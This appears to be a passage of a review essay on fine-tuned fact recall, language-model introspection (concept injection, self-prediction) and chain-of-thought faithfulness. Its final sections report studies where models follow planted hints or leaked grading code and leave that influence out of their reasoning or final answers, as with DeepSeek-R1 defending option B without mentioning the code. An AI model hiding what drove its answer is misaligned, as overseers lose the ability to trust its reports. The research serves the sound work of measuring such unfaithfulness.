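In the early layers, much of this effect comes from the last word. Replacing the state before the first layer is the same as changing the colon to "is". At layer 4, even a state from "The weather today is" gave 73.4%. By layer 6 this had fallen to 1.8%, while states from prompts that named a country still gave 70% to 78%. The later states evidently contain something the model computes only when the prompt names an entity.

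Much of the effect also lies along a single direction, which the researchers obtained by subtracting the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is". Neither prompt mentions capitals, yet adding this direction raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0.0% to 92.1%. A direction built from facts about people's birth years raised it to 91.0%. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were less clear. It already scored 60.3% on the list prompt without intervention, and a replacement vector with this direction removed still gave 94.4%, so that model seems to have other ways of handling the request.

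### Changing the state while the model learns

To find out whether the same state also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues went back to the copy that had seen only statements and trained it on the new facts again, with the text unchanged. This time, they added a vector to the state just before each answer:

$$d_f = \bar h_f - \bar h_{\text{statement}}$$

Here $\bar h_f$ is the average state for request form *f* and $\bar h_{\text{statement}}$ is the average for statements, both computed on facts not used in the test. For each sentence, the researchers randomly chose the list form, "Capital of X:", the question, or no shift. The model still read "The capital of X is Y", but it learned to predict Y from a state more like the one that "Capital of X:" produces. They then removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:", or its equivalent for birth years.

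| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards request forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

In the lookup matrix, training on one name changed only that name's column of scores. Similarly, training on the sentence may teach the model to produce Y from the state that follows "The capital of X is" without helping on prompts that lead to very different states. The test prompt wasn't used to compute the shift, but it ends in a colon, as do all three forms that were used. The random shifts also helped, especially in Qwen, so part of the gain there may come from training on more varied states.

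The models in this study have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned mostly invented facts from repeated templates. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms and that the effect depends on which request forms a model learned in pretraining. A large assistant was trained on many lists and questions, so a colon in a request is unlikely to make it fail. It could still fail on a form of request that was rare in its training.

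### When question training comes too late

Earlier work had found that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They also trained the models on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half.

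A model trained on a mix of biographies and questions from the start correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who appeared only in the biographies. A model that learned all the biographies first and the questions afterwards answered 9.7% correctly, although it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Giving each person five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, raised the second model's accuracy to 96.6%.

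Probes suggested that the model had learned something like "the person born on this date who studied this subject at this university works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those cues. The basic biographies always listed the facts in the same order, and as the model read one, a nearly linear probe could not identify the person's employer better than chance until just before the employer's name. With five varied biographies, the probe could identify the employer before the text had stated any of the six facts.

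This failure differs from the one in Pythia, though both look the same to someone asking questions. The statements about capitals contained only a country and its capital, so the model had little else to link the capital to, and changing the model's state before the answer was enough to retrieve the capital. In the biographies, the fact depended on preceding sentences that the question left out. The remedies also differ, because varied biographies teach the model to connect facts to names, while request forms teach it how to use such a connection.

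In both studies, though, training on some facts helped with others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with varied biographies and trained the model on questions about them. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their own biographies hadn't changed.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related pattern in ordinary pretrained models. They taught models arbitrary labels based on facts the models already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe, and tested whether a model that had learned the label for one place, such as Paris, extended it to another, such as Munich. In each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, success at this across 70 relations correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a linear probe could read the original facts from the model's states. The model's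 ability to recall those facts was a weaker predictor.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Asking what follows from a fact is a harder test than changing the wording of a question. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, and a strict grader required the right conclusion. When training repeated the same sentence in two formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence didn't consistently improve answers that required using the fact.

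O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another. When the training used repeated sentences, the model became unable to answer any question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. Yet in those cases, the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of its increase from training. Many of the wrong answers contained a fact that the model had learned later. The researchers caution that the probability of one sentence doesn't prove that the model could still recover the fact.

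Patching gives more direct evidence for questions that combine two facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen-2.5-7B biomedical facts until it recalled 99.6% of them, but it correctly answered only 12.4% of questions that required combining two. They then copied the model's states for the entity named in the question from one layer to another, which raised accuracy to 50.4%. The states came from the same prompt, so the patch added no outside information. They chose the most effective layers after trying every pair, so 50.4% is an upper limit on what such a change could recover.

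### Text that the model no longer has in front of it

Long prompts take a lot of compute to process, so developers of some systems temporarily train the model on a text instead of keeping it in the prompt, and ask about it afterwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, tested whether the model then treats the text as something it has just received.

The study compared two training methods. Plain encoding trains the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. The other method also gives each text a random identifier, such as "ctx-573277c6", and trains the model to produce the text after it. Another training example contains an instruction to treat the text as part of the current conversation whenever the identifier appears. When someone later asks a question, the prompt includes the identifier but not the text.

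The main tests used 197 short invented statements, such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483." In the Recall test, the model is asked for the registry code of Korvustre Wharf. In the Recognition test, it is asked "What information were you just told?", and an answer is correct only if it gives the place, the attribute and the code. The table gives the percentage correct on Recall, then on Recognition, for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

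| Method | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding, standard stopping rule | 6.1 / 0.5 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Plain encoding, 32 updates | 1.0 / 76.1 | 2.5 / 75.1 | 3.6 / 44.7 |
| Encoding with identifiers | 52.3 / 91.9 | 40.1 / 96.4 | 75.6 / 98.0 |

When the statement was in the prompt, the models almost always answered correctly. In one example from the Recognition test, the model with plain encoding denied having received any information, while the model trained with an identifier repeated the full statement. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were denials. A denial is also partly correct, since the prompt contains no earlier message. The statement is in the weights, and plain encoding gives the model no indication that it came from the current conversation.

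The Recall question names the place and the attribute, so it shares most of its words with the statement, while the Recognition question shares almost none. For Recognition, the model has to identify which statement in its weights the user means from the phrase "just told", so the result depends on how the model stored the statement's origin. When the researchers replaced the wording that described the text as part of the conversation with a neutral label, Recall hardly changed in any model. Recognition fell from 81.7% to 28.9% in the 4B model and from 95.4% to 77.7% in the 9B model, but rose from 58.4% to 76.1% in the largest.

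The identifier mattered too. In a test with longer texts, accuracy was 84% to 100% with the correct identifier and 1% to 8% with a false one. Simply telling a model with plain encoding to recall the encoded text left Recognition at 1.5% or below.

A model can also pass either test while failing the other. After 32 updates of plain encoding, the 4B model usually repeated the whole statement when asked what it had been told, but almost never gave the registry code when asked for it directly. When plain encoding changed the 9B model's last three attention layers instead of its last MLP layer, the model answered 23.9% of the Recall questions but none of the Recognition questions. A model that can't report having received a statement may therefore still answer a question about it.

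## Asking a model about its own language and its own processing

A question such as "What information were you just told?" is partly about the model itself. So are questions about which of two sentences a model rates as more natural, which word it predicts next, or how it reached an answer. For some of these questions, researchers can directly measure what the model does and compare that with its reply.

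Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison for knowledge of language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read the two probabilities directly, or can put the fragment in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and measure the probability of each answer. A model that did the second task perfectly would produce the same probabilities both times, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

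Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on predicting words, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging single sentences and comparing pairs of sentences. With a few exceptions, measuring the models' probabilities directly was at least as accurate as asking them questions. The two methods tended to agree less as the task and its wording moved further from next-word prediction. A model that accepts "Every child have studied" when asked about it may still give "Every child has studied" a higher probability. They conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

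Hu and Levy asked each model about something it computes whenever it processes text. A mismatch between the model's answer and its processing is therefore harder to blame on an ambiguous question than it is with comprehension questions about the meaning of garden-path sentences. However, all six models are now old, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

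Low agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities doesn't show whether the answers contain information about that particular model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They looked for introspection, which means reporting on one's own internal states through access that an outside observer lacks.

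Their first experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one of them ungrammatical. The direct score for a pair is the difference in log-probability:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted score, the researchers asked the model about the same sentences in eight different ways. Some prompts asked about each sentence separately. Others listed both and asked the model to choose "1" or "2". Models can favour one number regardless of the question, so each of these prompts came in two versions, $p_1$ with $S_1$ listed first and $p_2$ with $S_1$ listed second:

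$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{“2”}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{“1”}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose model A gives "Every child has studied" a log-probability of −18 and "Every child have studied" −22. The direct score is the difference, 4 nats, so the model makes the grammatical sentence about 55 times as probable. When the grammatical sentence comes first, the model answers "1" with probability 0.67 and "2" with 0.33. When it comes second, the model answers "2" with probability 0.80 and "1" with 0.20. The log ratios of the correct to the incorrect answer are 0.71 and 1.39, and the prompted score is their average, 1.05. Both scores are positive, so both methods pick the grammatical sentence.

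Now suppose model B is a twin of A that started training from different random numbers, and that its direct score for this pair is 2.5. A single pair can't show whether A's answer reflects A's score or B's. But if A's answers draw on its own probabilities, then across many pairs they should follow A's direct scores more closely than B's:

$$\text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\ \Delta\text{Direct}_A) > \text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\ \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

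The comparison needs a twin because A's answers and probabilities come from the same model. Even without introspection, A's answers could therefore match its own probabilities better than they match an unrelated model's.

All the models were better than chance by both methods, and most were highly accurate. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure, and larger ones did better when asked. Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was about 0.25. If two methods were each right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. Each method would then get right about two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

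For the twin test, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement among the models. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was not significantly higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a twin, of the same model before or after instruction tuning, or of another model in the same family. The correlation was lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, by 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar any two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

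Judging grammar might require an unusually sophisticated kind of introspection, so the second experiment asked only which of two words was a better continuation. It used 1,000 unfinished texts of each of four kinds: Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no right answer, so two models can't match each other just by both being right, which makes a model's own peculiarities easier to detect. The models were nearly perfect on the real texts. But a model's answers followed its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict on any of the four kinds, and the same was true among the largest models alone.

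So the answers do contain information about English, but A's answers predict its twin's probabilities about as well as A's own. The strictest part of this test covers few models, because only the OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had twins. The correlations are also so low that any advantage A had in predicting its own probabilities would be hard to see. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might give a different result.

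### Accuracy, access and process

People who trust a model's report about itself may be relying on any of three separate claims:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It comes from privileged access, meaning that it depends on internal information that an outside observer with the same evidence would not have.
3. It describes the process that produced the answer.

A model's explanation can be correct about the subject matter but wrong about the model's own processing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. This method is correct, but it isn't the one the network used. Many textbooks explain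 addition this way, so a model can give the explanation without any access to its own calculation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists misdescribed calculations as one way self-reports can be inaccurate. Even an accurate report may not show whether a model can inspect itself. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned to do so in training.

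*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a language model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. This didn't require privileged access to its processing, because a high temperature produces odder text and the sentence therefore gave clues. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

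The third claim can fail even when a report depends on an internal state. A model might detect uncertainty in its hidden states and report it correctly, even though that uncertainty had no effect on which answer it gave. Written reasoning has the same problem when it omits the evidence that determined the answer.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The evidence for privileged access is better when models predict their own behaviour. In one question, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gave a model the fragment "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the response it would have given. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Models did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same number of facts about the first model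 and tested both on new kinds of task.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, and more training examples raised this only to about 35%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against Llama's 36.6%.

Song and colleagues object that these models are too different to compare fairly, which is also why their own test needed twins. Another of Binder and colleagues' experiments is less open to this objection because it compares two versions of one model. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without including any questions about what it would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour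 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing "Fuji" internally, as it would when completing the fragment, and then extracting the second letter. If so, the answer depends on the same computation that would have produced the behaviour. But the answer gives only a property of the result, not how the model arrived at it.

Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write, probably because they can't work out a long text internally before answering. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

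A model's hidden states might contain information about itself that its answers don't reveal. Ashuach and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and the model's own states worked no better overall than another model's. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's.

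When the researchers looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own states predicted its correctness on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's states did. This held in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. There was no such advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that each model retrieves different facts from its weights.

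The selection of questions may exaggerate the gap. If the other model's states contain signs of that model's own success, those signs are misleading on exactly these questions. But they would still be information specific to one model, so the result supports privileged information about facts even if the gap is exaggerated. It shows what a trained classifier can read from the states, but not that the models can report it.

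### Concepts injected into a model's states

Lindsey tested reports more directly by changing a model's internal states and asking whether it detected the change. He obtained a vector for a concept such as "bread" by recording Claude's states after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

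At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes/no questions didn't make Claude say yes more often, so a general bias towards agreement is an unlikely explanation.

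Claude failed in most trials. It sometimes denied noticing anything while the concept was plainly affecting its text. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. Claude also described how the thought felt, and it may have made up those details.

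In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's response and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into Claude's states before that word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

 

Claude's answer therefore depended on both the visible text and a hidden state from before its response. A trustworthy report about reading would need this kind of dependence, though the hidden state here was artificial.

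Researchers have since found parts of this ability in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms under several prompt wordings. Before any assistant training, Gemma's answers reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo, the ability to tell these cases apart first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

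Assistant training also seems to suppress correct reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's states that underlies refusals, the detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They traced detection to features that respond to an injection by switching off other features, which produce a "no" by default. So when a model denies that anything is happening inside it, the denial may reflect this default more than a lack of information.

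Detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had no successes in 400 trials with an injected concept, where success meant that the model noticed the injection, named the concept immediately and stayed coherent. The model also gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Weaker injections left the text coherent but free of the concept, while stronger ones made the model repeat the concept in garbled text. The result is evidence against the idea that size and ordinary assistant training are enough for a model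 to detect injected concepts, but the test used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, so it doesn't show that Llama models lack the ability.

### What noticing a change requires

An injection changes the model's states but not the text, so a model that reliably detects it must be using internal information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this but question what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my states" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same occasions, so detecting an injection doesn't show that the model can tell the two apart.

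To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced the basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. When the researchers added a third answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama-3.1-70B's success on the basic task is consistent with the failure of the 405-billion-parameter version, because Singh and colleagues counted a detection even if the model did not name the concept.

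They also re-examined experiments that had seemed to show introspection, in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the vectors for the input words, before the first layer, did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

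Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires not only privileged access but also a representation about the model's own states, such as one marking a state as altered. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a state grew too large would detect many injections without any such representation. This demanding standard may not matter to someone who only wants to detect injections reliably, but it matters more to someone who hopes that a model able to detect them can also explain its answers.

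Two studies from late 2026 looked at what happens between a change and the report of it. In Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, a model reads nine numbered sentences, one of which the researchers alter internally, and must say which one. They followed OLMo 3 32B through its training and compared its answers with a linear probe at the position where it answers:

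| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could easily read the location of the altered sentence from the model's states, but the model could not report it. The probe had an advantage, since it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The probe was also right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network, so an alteration evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network can use it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model which locates an altered sentence may be using a surface-level signal, and that its success needn't extend to other reports about its processing. The released model's accuracy also depended on the test, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the change at layer 6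 instead of layer 0.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) went beyond probing and changed the components that produce the report. Their models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, had to identify which of ten words the researchers had altered, or answer "none". The models' accuracy in identifying the position, averaged over several ways of labelling the words, was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing.

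One small group of attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When Zou and colleagues redirected the later heads to a different word, the models most often reported that word instead. When they reset the earlier heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still supplied a position. Even in a very simple report, then, a model can answer that there was no change while information about where the change occurred is available in a form it normally uses.

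### When a report and a decision share a cause

Explaining a decision requires much more than noticing an injected vector. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) came closer to studying such explanations in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by giving a model preferences that they knew exactly and that common sense could not predict. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to hidden numerical weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The training included only the choices, not the weights.

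In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state each character's weights. They compared these with the weights that best explained its choices:

| Checkpoint during training | Correlation between choices and intended weights | Correlation between stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The earlier checkpoint of the model chose well but described its choices badly. The later checkpoint described its choices accurately, although nobody had trained it to do so. Good performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that a model can explain how it does the task.

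A model could describe its choices accurately even if the description and the choices had separate causes. To investigate this, Atkinson and colleagues trained further models for single characters, starting from each checkpoint, and estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The similarity between the contributions to the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

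They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for later layers to put it into words. In line with this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported its preferences badly did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

This is the most direct evidence here that a report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. However, in the comparison of components, all the accurate reporters came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity score might partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints. The preferences were also simple sums that the model learned in training, whereas an account of how it read a sentence would describe states it had computed moments before.

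The same kind of comparison could be applied to reading.

Researchers could ask a model to explain who did what in a garden-path sentence, then check whether the explanation depends on the same components as the model's next-word predictions. Hanna and Mueller's results for yes/no questions suggest that in Gemma-2-2B the two might share few components, even when the explanation is correct.

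## Reasoning traces that leave out the evidence that mattered

Many assistants write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning trace can leave out the evidence that decided the answer, even though it looks to a reader like a record of how the model used its prompt. For example, if someone pastes in a lease and six emails and asks who pays for a broken boiler, the assistant may quote clause 12 in its trace and conclude that the landlord does, when an email missing from the trace may have decided the answer.

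A reasoning trace can mislead readers about the input in three ways. It can misstate what the input says, omit a part that influenced the answer, or cite a part that made no difference. Readers can catch a misstatement, such as a wrong account of a lease clause, by checking the input. They can't find the other two errors this way, so researchers change the input and see whether the answer changes. If deleting an email from the input reverses the answer, the email influenced it, and a trace that doesn't mention the email has left out evidence that mattered.

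### Removing a news article from a forecast

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict real events. Each prompt contains some news articles and a question about a future event. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

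The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three responses. They also measured how much the wording of the trace changed. Traces differ somewhat even when the prompt stays the same, so they used the difference between two similarity scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{trace}} = \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{shortened})$$

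The first term compares traces for the original prompt with each other, and the second compares them with traces for the prompt without the article. Suppose removing an article lowers the forecast from 70% to 58%, while the two similarities are 0.40 and 0.41. Removing the article then changed the forecast, but it changed the trace no more than rerunning the original prompt would.

The forecast moved by more than five points in 460 of the 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the trace showed no change beyond chance. Across all comparisons, changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the trace (rank correlation 0.215).

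The 23% figure is a rough estimate of how often the reasoning trace left out an article that influenced the forecast. Averages of three responses are noisy, so some forecasts may have moved by chance. The similarity score also measures wording rather than content. When an article is removed, the trace could lose the one fact that came from it and otherwise read much the same, or it could change a great deal even though the original trace never cited the article.

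In a second test, the researchers added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it for 81.2% of the questions. For another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it for only 12 questions (2.5%). This count is generous to the model, because citing the article in one of three responses to a question was enough to count as mentioning it. Of the individual responses that adopted the false evidence, 3.8% did not mention it.

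These rates don't show that the model's traces are more likely to reveal the influence of false articles than of real ones. The rates have different denominators, as Sarfati and colleagues warn, and they come from tests that measure different things. One test checks whether the wording of the trace changed, and the other checks whether the trace cited a particular article. Revealing the influence of false articles also gave little protection against them, since the model usually accepted them as true.

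### What the forecasting probes detect

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer would be correct. Across both tests, when they removed or added an article, the probe's output and the stated forecast moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.565. In the 107 cases where the trace had not changed, the two moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

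The researchers overstate what this probe does by calling it a "lie detector". The probe estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model's stated probability expresses much the same thing, so the two should move together. The probe doesn't identify which article influenced the forecast or detect that the trace omits it. An auditor would still have to remove the article and run the model again, and the new forecast would show the change without any probe.

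Another experiment suggests why an article can affect the forecast without affecting the trace. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning block to make a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer immediately. On 67% of questions in the main test set, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Across the test set, its stated confidence was also similar, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model could have reached some of the matching answers in different ways, but for most questions it evidently didn't need the trace to arrive at its forecast.

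A reasoning trace can also leave out the influence of what a model learned in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models that had to forecast events from before the end of their training data as if they didn't know the outcomes. It reports that models trained for reasoning differed most from models that really didn't know, even though their traces looked the cleanest.

### Hints that change the answer

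In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a built-in bias, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning traces justified the new answers on other grounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

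Young's own experiment used 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered each question without a hint, then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if

$$a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}} \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}}$$

Here $a_{\text{base}}$ is the answer without the hint, $a_{\text{hint}}$ is the answer with it, and $a_{\text{target}}$ is the option the hint points to. If a model answers C without the hint, but B after reading that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, the professor's opinion is the likely cause of the change. A trace that contains only scientific reasons for B leaves out that cause.

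This happened in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear relationship to size. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged when influential |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
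| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same traces and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1's rate in the main study was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to the main study's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement, and to possible changes to the model.

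People who read only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers may leave out most of the reasoning because they are shorter.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

Anthropic reported that hint tests had stopped working on some later models because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it. But the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out some mentions of the hints.

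All thirty models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The researchers could test a correct hint only on questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without a hint. When the researchers excluded questions that a model ever answered correctly without the hint, the gap fell to 19 points. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that a hint influenced the model only if the model rarely changes its answer without one.

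One of DeepSeek-R1's responses shows how hard it can be to classify a trace as faithful or unfaithful. R1 was asked what to do about an 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin. The prompt contained leaked grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a court order to appoint a guardian. R1's trace repeatedly mentioned the code but ended by choosing C, to respect the patient's refusal. The visible response chose B and defended it on medical and legal grounds, without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because the trace referred to the code, while Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the trace had argued against relying on the code.

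Emails and documents that an assistant opens with software tools can also influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 open models using 5,100 prompts. One prompt concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also revealed the user's politics. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

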